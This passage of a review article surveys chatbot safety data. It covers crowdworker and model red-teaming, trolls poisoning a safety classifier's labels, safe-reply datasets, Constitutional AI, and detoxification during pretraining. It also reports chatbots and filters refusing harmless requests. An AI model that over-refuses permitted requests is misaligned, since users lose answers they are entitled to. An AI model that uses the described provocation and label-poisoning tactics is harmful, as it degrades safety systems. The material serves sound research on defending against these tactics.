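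The effect of adding provoked conversations may depend on the rest of the training data. *TRACE* (2026) combines 4,000 provoked conversations with 2,400 ordinary ones and a further set that approach a sensitive subject but end in a harmless request. Without this further set, a model could learn to refuse whenever a conversation becomes tense. Each conversation also yields one training example per user message, so the model learns to judge the conversation at every stage.

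Other researchers still prefer a separate model. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderator fine-tuned on human-labelled conversations. The moderator checks for harmful intent spread over several messages and warns the chatbot, whereas the classifier in BlenderBot's two-stage system substituted a stock reply.

### Gaps in coverage and changing attacks

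Provoked conversations cover only the subjects that people or models happen to write about. After Zhang and colleagues expanded their collection to 36,371 messages, only 145 were about medicine and 302 about drugs. They then generated more messages on the subjects that had few, until each of 12 categories had over 3,000. When trained on equal amounts of data, DialoGPT became safer with the expanded collection than with the original, especially on the five subjects the original covered least.

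Favouring whatever succeeds in provoking the chatbot can make the data even less varied. Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a question-writing model that drew offensive replies over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. Something similar may happen with people. Xu and colleagues found that workers who did well at provoking a chatbot on their first attempt were more likely to do the task again. This made collection more efficient but probably also gave a few people's favourite tactics more weight.

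All of those workers lived in the United States and wrote in English. *Multi-SFT* (2026) reuses an existing set of provoking prompts in English, French and Spanish, and uses a language model to write new ones for Italian and German that suit the local culture. The same model writes the safe replies. Speakers of Italian and German would have to judge whether the model's provocations are culturally typical and match what users would write in those languages.

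People also change their attacks in response to the defence, so a fixed dataset gradually comes to reflect what worked against older chatbots. In *Build it, Break it, Fix it*, the classifier retrained after the first round scored 71.8 on new messages from that round but only 32.1 on messages from the third, when workers were facing a newer version. Xu and colleagues call abusive content "a moving target" and recommend updating the tests repeatedly.

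Repeating the collection exposes more people to abuse. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue contains about 31,000 offensive messages, and at least three people labelled each one, which adds up to more than 90,000 readings. Workers also had to write much of the abuse. Xu and colleagues do not report how this affected them. Language models can do most of the writing, but people still have to read a sample to check the labels.

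### Learning from live users

Users of a public chatbot provoke it without being paid, and they can mark which messages are unsafe, but some of them lie. Tay had shown what can happen when a chatbot learns from everyone who talks to it. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, measured how much false labels damage a safety classifier, using real messages from Build it, Break it, Fix it and simulated users who labelled about ten messages each. Honest users labelled everything correctly. In one setting, half of the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. In another, half were "gaslight trolls", who submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked all of them as safe.

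To detect bad labels, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. They then removed individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, all data from users with too many disagreements, or both. The table gives the final classifier's error rate on clean test messages.

| What the researchers removed | Honest users only | Half trolls who reverse labels | Half gaslight trolls |
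|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users and labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| All bad data, identified with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

When trolls reversed labels, removing both suspicious users and suspicious labels recovered most of the lost accuracy. Removing only the suspicious users worked less well because it also discarded the correct labels these trolls sometimes gave.

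A gentler method scores each message x by combining the evidence about the message with the evidence about its author:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(the user's other messages)

Here f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives the user's label, g is the average of f over the user's other messages, and α sets their relative weights. Suppose a user marks a message as safe, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.4. With α at 0.5, the score is 0.65 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but 0.3 if they average 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the developers would keep the label in the first case and discard it in the second. This method reduced the error to 15% with trolls who reversed labels, and it did not increase the error when all users were honest.

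Every form of removal made the results worse with gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that the classifier could not learn to recognise subtle offence because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of it. It would then tend to accept the trolls' false labels and reject some honest ones. A modest set of trusted, paid labels for difficult messages might help, though the study did not test this.

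The researchers also tried the scoring method on 527 user messages from the public BlenderBot 3. Taking a user's other messages into account identified bad messages more accurately than judging each message alone. But these users had not labelled anything, and the researchers did not retrain the chatbot on the remaining messages. They leave open whether errors would build up or correct themselves over many rounds of learning from users.

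## Safe replies written by people and by language models

Provoked conversations supply only the user's half of a training example, so a person or a model has to write the reply that the chatbot should imitate. Different safe replies teach different behavior. If a user says that women belong in the kitchen, the chatbot could change the subject, disagree, or explain what is wrong with the remark. If the chatbot made the remark and the user complains, it could apologise. A toxicity classifier might label all of these replies safe, but a user would not find them equally good.

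In *ProsocialDialog*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) object to stock replies that change the subject because they interrupt the conversation and can shut down harmless talk about gender or race, which excludes the people it concerns. Several groups have therefore collected safe replies that respond to what the user said.

### Apologising after a complaint

*SaFeRDialogues* deals with conversations in which one person objects to the other's toxic message. BlenderBot often made things worse when it replied to the objection. In one test conversation, the first speaker mocked the idea that the second had any value in their family, and the second objected to being attacked. BlenderBot then replied as the first speaker, denying that it had attacked anyone and calling the second speaker a loser.

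The researchers took 7,049 four-message excerpts from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, each ending in an unsafe message. Crowdworkers wrote complaints about the unsafe messages. Other crowdworkers answered the complaints in the role of the person who had sent the unsafe message, with instructions to be polite, acknowledge the criticism and steer the conversation in a friendlier direction. After a separate check, the researchers kept 7,881 of the 11,246 answers.

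They then fine-tuned BlenderBot on these conversations and on ordinary small talk, weighted equally, because they expected a model trained only on apologies to apologise constantly. The small talk originally came with short descriptions of the speakers' characters, but the complaint data did not. When the researchers kept the descriptions, 25% of the model's replies in general conversation contained the word "sorry", and only 40% of those replies suited the context. The model had apparently learned to treat a missing description as a cue to apologise, so the researchers removed the descriptions from the final version.

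| Measure | BlenderBot | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Apologies in response to complaints | 19% | about 90% |
| Replies to complaints that a classifier judged safe | 76.0% | 100% |
| Small-talk replies containing "sorry" | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity on small talk | 11.6 | 11.8 |

Human judges thought the fine-tuned model's replies were more likely than BlenderBot's to lead to a civil conversation in 83% of comparisons. They made the same judgment in 81% of comparisons with the two-stage system, which answered complaints by changing the subject, and they found the fine-tuned model's apologies more engaging by 65% to 35%. DialoGPT fine-tuned with the new data also beat DialoGPT fine-tuned on small talk alone by 86% to 14%, so general training in politeness does not explain the result.

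The model's apologies were repetitive. Five sentences made up 85% of its answers to complaints, and all five contained "I'm sorry, I", a phrase found in only 2% of the human answers. The researchers suggest that a decoding method other than beam search would give more variety. The model also apologised when nobody had accused it. In a conversation about the history of voting, a user called the exclusion of women sexist, and the model apologised as if it had made a sexist remark. Apologising does not change the model's parameters, so the chatbot can promise to reflect on a remark and then repeat it in the next conversation.

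Si and colleagues tested whether this training also prevents toxic replies. They sent the fine-tuned version of the large BlenderBot the 3,000 harmless-looking messages that GPT-2 had written. The share of toxic replies fell from 6.67% to 2.77%. On a harder set of messages, it fell only from 9.90% to 5.73%. Each message started a new conversation, so the chatbot had nothing to apologise for, and the improvement probably came from the civil tone of the new training replies. A safety filter reduced the share on the first set to 0.80%, but Si and colleagues judged that it reduced usefulness much more than the training did, because it withheld proper answers to harmless messages.

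### Disagreeing and giving a reason

An apology does not help when the user is the one making hateful remarks. Natural data contain few replies that object to such remarks, so Kim and colleagues set out to create them on a large scale. GPT-3 wrote the messages of a speaker with bad opinions or plans, and crowdworkers wrote replies objecting to them. This spared the workers from inventing unpleasant messages, though they still had to read them.

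Each conversation began with a situation, such as somebody hoping to send spam, from one of three existing collections of moral judgements and biased posts. GPT-3 turned the situation into a message, then drafted a question from the partner and an answer. A worker then chose or wrote one or two "rules of thumb", such as "It's bad to intentionally disrupt others", and wrote a reply based on them. GPT-3 continued the conversation and the worker replied again, up to a total of six messages. The instructions, which drew on psychological research about what makes people receptive to criticism, encouraged workers to ask questions first, show empathy and suggest a better course of action.

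Three other workers checked each conversation for incoherent messages and harsh feedback. The researchers had 13.9% of the conversations redone after the first round of checks and 3.5% after the second. The finished dataset has 58,137 conversations and 331,362 messages.

Kim and colleagues used it to train a chatbot called Prost, starting from the same kind of Reddit-pretrained model as BlenderBot. They added six sets of ordinary conversations, since they warn that ProsocialDialog alone could produce a negative chatbot. One version of Prost writes only a reply. The other first writes a rule of thumb. With c for the context, r for the rule and u for the reply, it learns

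p(r, u | c) = p(r | c) · p(u | r, c)

so that each reply depends on a rule the model has just stated. The researchers tested both versions on offensive Reddit comments from ToxiChat and used classifiers to label the replies.

| Model | Disagrees | Agrees | Flagged as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 6.6% | 13.8% | 29.6% |
| BlenderBot | 14.0% | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| BlenderBot 2 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
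| InstructGPT (GPT-3 after preference training) | 3.3% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| Prost, reply only | 14.8% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Prost, rule and reply | 38.7% | 4.6% | 19.3% |

The version that states a rule disagreed far more often than any other model, but the classifier also flagged it three times as often as the reply-only version. Kim and colleagues think many of these flags are false alarms. A sentence such as "It's not right to think gays are animals" repeats the insult to reject it, and classifiers handle negation poorly. As evidence, they found negations in 88% of the replies from the version that states a rule and 72% of those from the reply-only version. Only human judges could determine how many of the flagged replies were offensive.

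A developer who compared the two versions by offensiveness alone would choose the one that objects to hateful remarks less often. InstructGPT scores best on that measure, but about 90% of its replies took no side, and Kim and colleagues argue that a neutral answer to a hateful remark can seem to condone it.

Almost all of the crowdworkers lived in the United States, and most were white and liberal-leaning. The rules of thumb reflect their norms, so a chatbot trained on these rules may sound preachy or wrong to people elsewhere.

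### Rewriting the unsafe part

Sometimes most of a toxic reply is fine. In an example from *SAFECONV* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a user wants to punch someone for eating his doughnut. The toxic reply calls the user a fool and adds that such a small matter is not worth a fight. The safe alternative keeps the advice but calls him too impulsive instead of a fool.

The dataset contains 160,000 short Chinese exchanges from the social network Weibo, of which 26,847 have unsafe replies. Three annotators worked on each exchange, marking the words that made a message unsafe and writing a safe alternative to each unsafe reply. They were told to avoid answers such as "OK" that would end the conversation. The marked words do seem to make the replies unsafe, since a safety classifier stopped flagging 96.7% of the replies it had flagged before when the researchers hid those words from it.

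Zhang and colleagues used the safe alternatives to train a separate rewriter rather than to retrain a chatbot. The rewriter corrects a chatbot's reply after a classifier has flagged it, so this two-stage system offers a better substitute than a non sequitur. It reduced unsafe replies from four Chinese chatbots by 60% to 68%. Further training of the rewriter, with the classifier's output as the reward, raised the reduction to 80% to 86%. Because the same classifier was used to measure these reductions, the researchers also had people label a sample. The labelers judged 92.6% of the replies unsafe before rewriting, 36.5% after rewriting, and 9.7% when the rewriter had received the further training.

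A version of the rewriter given only the reply, without the user's message, left 21% to 59% more unsafe replies than the full version. This is a reason to write safe replies for a particular context instead of cleaning up sentences in isolation. The rewriter sometimes copied the unsafe reply unchanged, which the researchers attribute to training pairs in which the unsafe and safe replies were nearly identical. It also sometimes removed an insult but kept its sense, as when it changed "He is such a stupid person" to "He is such a person".

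### Drafting, criticising and revising by machine

In these datasets, people wrote the safe replies. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, gave that job to a language model. They worked at Anthropic and wanted to train an assistant without any human labels for harm. Their "constitution" is a list of 16 written principles. The first stage of their method has since become a common pattern for producing synthetic safe replies:

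1. **Prompt.** Collect messages that are likely to draw a harmful answer. Bai and colleagues had 42,496 from people who had tried to provoke an assistant, and a language model wrote another 140,335.
2. **Draft.** An assistant trained only to be helpful answers each message, often harmfully.
3. **Critique.** Pick a principle at random and ask the same assistant what is wrong with its answer. One version asks for anything harmful, racist, sexist, toxic or illegal.
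4. **Revision.** Ask the assistant to rewrite the answer in light of the critique. Bai and colleagues repeated the critique and revision to get four revisions of each answer.
5. **Filter.** Discard revisions that are still bad. Bai and colleagues describe no such step at this stage and trained on the revisions from every round.
6. **Fine-tune.** Train a pretrained model on the original messages paired with the revised answers, leaving out the drafts and critiques. Bai and colleagues mixed in two helpful answers to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts to keep the model useful.

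Harm in this study covers much more than toxicity. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi network. The draft recommends an app, the critique calls this an invasion of privacy, and the revision advises against it.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions kept raising the harmlessness score, which came from a model trained on human preferences, but the helpfulness score fell. The gains from later revisions are uncertain because such scores are less reliable when they are high.

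Crowdworkers judged the fine-tuned model less harmful than the helpful-only assistant, but more harmful than an assistant trained on human preferences about both helpfulness and harm. It was also less helpful than either. The larger improvement came from a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles. Too much of this training again produced stock phrases, such as assurances that users are "valid, valued, and cared for".

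Bai and colleagues also wanted the model to explain its objections. Their previous assistant had often answered sensitive questions with a canned refusal, because crowdworkers comparing answers to harmful requests had preferred evasive ones. The revised answers were rarely evasive. A chatbot that learns to refuse can also refuse harmless requests, which makes it less useful.

### How bad examples get into synthetic data

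Each step of this procedure can introduce errors. The assistant in *Constitutional AI* sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers put worked examples in the prompt. Critiques from the largest model were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. Skipping the critique made little difference to the harmlessness score for large models, but it made the revisions worse for small ones.

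A filter can catch some of the bad revisions, but it also makes mistakes. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* that developers now typically treat synthetic text as unreliable until it passes a verifier, a reward model or a correctness check. In *Using Information Retrieval Techniques to Automatically Repurpose Existing Dialogue Datasets*, Ajayi, Negi and colleagues (2024) replaced each unsafe reply in a dataset with the most relevant safe reply from elsewhere in the dataset, without writing new replies. The classifier that decided which replies were safe was only 75% accurate, so they required it to approve each reply twice, once by itself and once with its context. An unsafe reply that passed both checks could still be reused as the answer to several messages.

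Human checks also have limits. In *SAFECONV*, one of the researchers read 100 exchanges from each batch of 10,000 and returned the batch if more than five contained an error. A batch with errors in 8% of its exchanges would still pass this check about 18% of the time.

Methods from 2026, such as *Multi-SFT* and Tan and colleagues' rewriting of web text, also use a language model to write the safe text, so their data could contain similar errors.

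The choice of model to write the data may also matter. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on text from several sources. Its own text improved it most, followed by text from a larger model of the same generation. Text from a newer, more capable Qwen model helped less, and text from another company's model often made it worse. The study tested reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the models wrote without a prompt, so the results may not apply to safe replies. They still suggest that the most capable model may not write the best training data. The model that writes the data can also pass on its biases.

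### Comparing synthetic conversations with human ones

In *AUGESC*, Zheng, Sabour and colleagues (2022) compared synthetic and human data unusually directly. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, on 100 conversations from ESConv, a set of 1,300 in which crowdworkers comforted people with everyday problems. They then gave the model 8,950 opening messages about new problems and had it complete each conversation ten times.

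Automatic rules removed 27.3% of the 89,500 conversations. The most common reason was that messages were too long or too short (8.0%), followed by an uneven number of messages from the two speakers (5.2%). Other conversations were unfinished or had one speaker talking several times in a row. These rules all concern form, and Zheng and colleagues did not filter for toxicity because they feared the available detectors would introduce new biases.

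The remaining 65,000 conversations were about as toxic as the human ones according to Perspective API, but people rated their quality slightly lower.

| Measure | Human conversations | Synthetic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity score (0 to 1) | 0.0613 | 0.0597 |
| Average insult score (0 to 1) | 0.0786 | 0.0823 |
| Unsafe content, rated by people (0 to 3) | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Consistency, rated by people (0 to 3) | 2.56 | 2.34 |
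| Coherence, rated by people (0 to 3) | 2.42 | 2.19 |

The differences in toxicity are too small to matter, and neither kind of conversation is consistently more toxic. An average could hide a few very toxic messages, but the human raters read 60 conversations of each kind and found only mild cases, such as talk about alcohol. The differences in consistency and coherence were statistically significant. In one synthetic conversation, a speaker mourns a dog he had raised for 14 years and later gives its age as 13.

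Zheng and colleagues also generated conversations between two copies of BlenderBot. These had the lowest rating for unsafe content, at 0.03, but also the lowest for helpfulness, at 1.49 compared with 2.12 for the GPT-J conversations. They suspect that BlenderBot's safety training made it avoid sensitive subjects, and it is hard to comfort people without discussing what upsets them. Choosing synthetic data by toxicity score alone would have favoured the least helpful conversations.

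Despite its flaws, the synthetic data was useful. Sixty people each talked about a problem of their choice to two versions of BlenderBot, one trained only on human conversations and the other also trained on the synthetic ones. Overall, 58% preferred the version trained on both, and 28% preferred the other. The study did not measure whether the extra training changed how often the chatbot gave toxic replies.

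### Safe examples in the prompt

Developers can also use safe replies without any training, by putting them in the prompt. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this. When a message arrives, the system searches the 42,000 training conversations in ProsocialDialog for similar ones. It places up to ten of them ahead of the current conversation, and the model replies in the manner of these examples.

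They compared this with fine-tuning OPT-6.7B, an openly available language model from Meta, on ProsocialDialog, SaFeRDialogues and three sets of small talk. The test messages came from DiaSafety, a separate collection of messages that tend to draw unsafe replies.

| Version of OPT-6.7B | Safe according to a dialogue classifier | Safe according to Perspective API | Relevant to the message, by an automatic measure |
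|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.8% | 74.4% | 88.0% |
| Ten safe examples in the prompt | 77.6% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| Fine-tuned on safe replies | 74.2% | 94.5% | 73.5% |

The two safety measures give different results about which method is better. Meade and colleagues rely mainly on the dialogue classifier because other researchers had questioned whether Perspective API results can be reproduced. Perspective API also scores only the reply, without its context, and they suspect that it wrongly flags replies that argue with a hateful remark, much as happened with Prost. The prompt does clearly better on relevance. In one reply to a racist question, a fine-tuned model called the question "a bit racist" and then proposed "an intervention for this friend", although nobody had mentioned a friend.

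In a human comparison using the larger OPT-30B, judges found the replies generated with examples more considerate and more coherent than those generated without. They also found the replies with examples more engaging on DiaSafety, by 54.2% to 26.7%, but found the unchanged model more engaging on messages from ProsocialDialog, by 45.8% to 35.3%. The ProsocialDialog result is an exception to Meade and colleagues' conclusion that making replies safer did not make them worse in other ways. The replies also became more alike when the model was given examples.

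Kim and colleagues added rules of thumb to GPT-3's prompt instead of examples. A separate model called Canary generated a rule to suit each conversation. Judges preferred the resulting replies two to three times as often as those generated without a rule.

The main advantage of using the prompt is that developers can add a few examples the same day users discover a new weakness. But the chatbot has to process the examples every time it replies, which adds computation. Anyone who runs an open model can also leave the examples out, just as they can leave out a safety classifier. Meade and colleagues tested only conversations of one or two exchanges, and a long conversation would leave less room for examples.

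### How much safe data is enough

Few of these studies varied the amount of safe data. Meade and colleagues varied the number of safe examples in the prompt, and the share of safe replies rose as they added more. On ProsocialDialog, examples similar to the conversation worked best, but randomly chosen ones also helped considerably. On DiaSafety, choosing examples by shared keywords was not clearly better than choosing them at random. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model what kind of reply the developers want, even when the examples are about other subjects.

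The evidence on how much training data is needed comes mostly from experiments that tried a single amount and found it sufficient. Training on about 6,300 conversations from SaFeRDialogues raised BlenderBot's rate of apologies from 19% to about 90%. *SAFECONV* used only 1,284 failed rewrites to train its rewriter further. Meade and colleagues cite a finding by Zhou and colleagues that even a small number of high-quality replies can make a model much safer. A few thousand good examples may therefore be enough to teach one kind of reply, but none of these experiments establishes a minimum.

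*Constitutional AI* varied the number of times the assistant revised each answer. Most of the improvement came with the first revision, and helpfulness fell with later ones, so a developer with a limited budget would probably do better to revise more answers once than the same answers four times.

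## Labels and synthetic text added during pretraining

A chatbot is trained on conversation data late, after it has been trained on billions of words of web text. Fine-tuning on polite conversations removed only about half of the toxic replies that BlenderBot had learned from Reddit. Several research groups have therefore changed the pretraining text, or continued pretraining an existing model before fine-tuning it for conversation.

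Early changes may also last longer. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave several models of 1.7 billion parameters the same safety fine-tuning, then fine-tuned them again on school mathematics. Afterwards, the model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, nearly four times as many as before the mathematics training, while a model with safety data in its pretraining complied with 8.4%. However, the non sequiturs that Xu and colleagues put into pretraining gave little protection after fine-tuning on polite text that contained none.

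### From continuations to conversations

Most of these experiments score short continuations of a text instead of replies to a person, and report the probability of toxicity over 25 continuations per prompt.

The results arguably matter for chatbots, because a chatbot is built from a pretrained model's parameters. But they are better evidence about the model developers start with than about the replies users will see. A model that finishes a hateful sentence politely might still agree with that sentence when a user sends it, and continuation tests do not check for this. Later training can also shrink or reverse a difference between two pretrained models.

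### Clean text written by the model itself

*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) compared five models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text. All five had a toxicity probability between 57% and 59%, which suggests that toxicity depends on the training text, not model size.

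They then had each model produce its own cleaner training text:

1. The model writes 100,000 documents of up to 1,000 tokens each.
2. Perspective API scores them, and the researchers keep the less toxic half.
3. The model trains on these 50,000 documents with the usual next-token loss.

The older method selects the least toxic 2% of 7.5 million web documents, or 150,000 documents, three times as many. The table shows the results for the model with 1.3 billion parameters.

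| Text used for further training | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| Online comments that people had labelled non-toxic | 61% | 11.51 | 54.6% |
| Least toxic web documents | 43% | 10.40 | 54.7% |
| The model's own text | 38% | 11.22 | 54.6% |
| The model's own text, continued from non-toxic openings | 37% | 11.19 | 54.4% |

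Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage of self-written text to a mismatch between ordinary training and use. In training, a model predicts each token from words that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own words. Training on its own text removes the mismatch but raises perplexity by 10%, compared with 2% for web documents. Perspective API both selected the text and scored the results, but human judges also found the self-written text more effective.

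The method worked less well on larger models. It removed 37% of toxic outputs from a model with 8.3 billion parameters, but only 27% from the one with 530 billion.

### Toxicity labels attached to documents

Another approach keeps the toxic text in the training data but labels it as toxic. Gehman and colleagues tried an early version on GPT-2, putting a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker in front of some documents in a further round of training. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) used labels from the start of pretraining.

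The researchers cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens before scoring it, because a whole document can score low even if it contains a toxic passage. One document scored 0.09, but its parts averaged 0.24. Perspective API gave 4.1% of the samples a score of 0.5 or more. The researchers put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" in front of 90% of these, and a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" in front of 90% of the samples that scored below 0.1. About 65% of the corpus received no label. They mixed labelled and unlabelled samples to help the model generalise.

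A second version used a short numerical label, "toxicity: 0.5" or "toxicity: 0.1", and worked slightly less well. Attaching each sample's exact score worked much worse, perhaps because each label appeared too rarely for the model to learn its meaning.

The researchers trained models with 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters from scratch. The table gives the results for the largest. The last column shows how well the model recognises offensive text, where a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

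| Treatment | Probability of toxicity | Average accuracy on five tasks | Recognition of offensive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 64.9% | 54.7 |
| Toxic samples replaced with non-toxic ones | 28% | 64.8% | 61.0 |
| Labels in training only | 30% | 65.3% | 61.7 |
| Labels in training, and a non-toxic label before each prompt | 11% | not reported | not reported |

Adding labels to the training data reduced toxicity slightly less than filtering did. Toxicity fell by a large amount only when the researchers also put the non-toxic label in front of every prompt, so the method depends on whoever runs the model to add it. Anyone with access to the model's full input can leave the label out, or use the toxic one to get more toxic text.

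Prabhumoye and colleagues did not try the same sentence on the unlabelled model, which might also have responded to it, though other evidence suggests the effect would have been small. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) put a request for respectful text in front of prompts to four ordinary pretrained models. The request helped one model moderately and the other three little or not at all. The labelled model therefore probably learned to follow the instruction from the labels in its training data.

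Both methods raised perplexity only slightly. Compared with a similar model of 357 million parameters, labels raised perplexity by 0.85% and lowered the probability of toxicity by 60%, while self-written text raised perplexity by 9% and lowered the probability of toxicity by 38%.

### Harmful documents rewritten as lessons

Maini and colleagues changed the harmful text itself. Two classifiers rated web documents from 0 (safe) to 5, and each document was assigned the higher rating. A language model then rewrote documents rated 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons, keeping the facts and explaining the harm. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The rewritten collection contains about 100 billion tokens.

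The researchers turned documents rated 4 or 5 into conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. They also turned these conversations into articles, which they call moral education, about the ethical questions involved.

Finally, they inserted a harmfulness tag at random places in unsafe passages, without replacing any text, so that it made up 5% of the length. The model's probability of producing the tag then serves as a warning during generation. At each step, a modified beam search looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate texts most likely to continue with the tag.

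| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics fine-tuning | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | not reported |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Harmfulness tags added | about 8% | not reported |

Training on only the safest documents made the model less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The timing of the tags also mattered, as about 30% of harmful requests still succeeded when the researchers introduced the tags only in fine-tuning.

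The study measures compliance with harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence about insults or agreement with hateful remarks. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in over-refusal, but its test on 300 harmless requests found none.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applies the same principle to misalignment. It reports that adding synthetic documents to pretraining made models less misaligned, that this benefit complemented later training, and that general ability barely changed.

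### A small set of text that works on many models

Rewriting 100 billion tokens is expensive, and pretraining a model again costs even more. Lu and colleagues instead looked for a small set of text that would make any existing model less toxic. They began by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, on 25,150 examples of hate speech. This gave them a toxic model to compare with the original, or base, model. They then generated text that the base model found more probable than the toxic one did, using the score

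s(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x)

Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.2 and another 0.1, while the toxic model gives them 0.4 and 0.02. The base model alone would pick the first token twice as often as the second. The method instead samples in proportion to the ratio of base to toxic probability, which is 0.5 for the first token and 5 for the second, so it picks the second ten times as often. To keep the text readable, it samples only from tokens whose base-model probability is at least a tenth of the highest.

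A short derivation explains why training on such text should reduce toxicity. Let θ_base and θ_toxic be the parameters of the two models. If they are close together, then

log p_toxic(x) ≈ log p_base(x) + (θ_toxic − θ_base) · ∇ log p_base(x)

and therefore

s(x) ≈ −(θ_toxic − θ_base) · ∇ log p_base(x)

Training on a text x moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log p_base(x). A high score means this direction points away from the change that made the model toxic. The derivation applies only to the model that produced the text, so whether the text works on other models has to be tested.

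Lu and colleagues generated 640 texts of at most 256 tokens and fine-tuned three larger models on them. The Detoxify classifier scored the continuations. Variety is the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to length. The exam questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Probability of toxicity | Variety | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
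| OPT-6.7B | 78% → 28% | 0.44 → 0.30 | 34.4% → 30.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 60% → 33% | 0.46 → 0.25 | 39.3% → 34.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 58% → 29% | 0.45 → 0.27 | 41.7% → 36.3% |

The text clearly works on models other than GPT-2, but its side effects are larger than they appear. Random guessing would score 25% on the exam questions, so LLaMA2-7B lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The loss of variety may come from repetition, since 3,000 training steps of eight texts each amount to about 37 passes through the same 640 texts.

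It is also unclear how much the contrast with the toxic model contributed. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary GPT-2 text at a lower learning rate, which means smaller changes at each step. At that rate, the specially generated text did only slightly better by Detoxify's scores. The probability of toxicity was 42% against 46% for Falcon-7B and 55% against 57% for LLaMA2-7B. Perspective API showed a larger advantage, at 20% against 33% for Falcon-7B and 35% against 42% for LLaMA2-7B. The researchers ran no such control at the higher learning rate, which produced the large reductions in the table.

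LLaMA2-7B-chat, one of the models tested, had already been fine-tuned for conversation. On prompts about disability, a subject missing from the hate speech used to make the toxic model, the higher learning rate reduced the probability of toxicity from 26% to 13%. Accuracy on exam questions also fell, from 43.4% to 36.3%. The lower learning rate raised the probability of toxicity to 30%. Text from GPT-2 resembles raw web text, so a little training on it may have weakened the chat model's earlier safety training.

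*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines this contrast with rewriting. A language model rewrites hate speech in acceptable terms while a small toxic model runs alongside it. At each step, the system lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model scores highest relative to the rewriting model. It produces several versions and keeps the one that best balances low toxicity with closeness to the original meaning.

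Further training on the rewritten text reduced GPT-2 XL's probability of toxicity from 54% to 18%. In a simpler version with one draft per text, rewriting alone reduced it to 48%, and rewriting with the contrast reduced it to 26%. The two sets of rewrites were equally close in meaning to the originals, so word choice seems to matter a great deal.

### Toxic text added on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a mix of filtered web text and toxic text from 4chan. They kept the amount of filtered text fixed and added enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the total.

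They then steered the finished models. For each of the network's attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens), they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish toxic from harmless text based on the head's activity. As the model generated text, they applied a weak, medium or strong shift to the activity of the 30 selected heads, away from the toxic direction.

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic text. ToxiGen is a second set of prompts. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. Cross-entropy loss is the average next-token loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

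| Pretraining data and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, no steering | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
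| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

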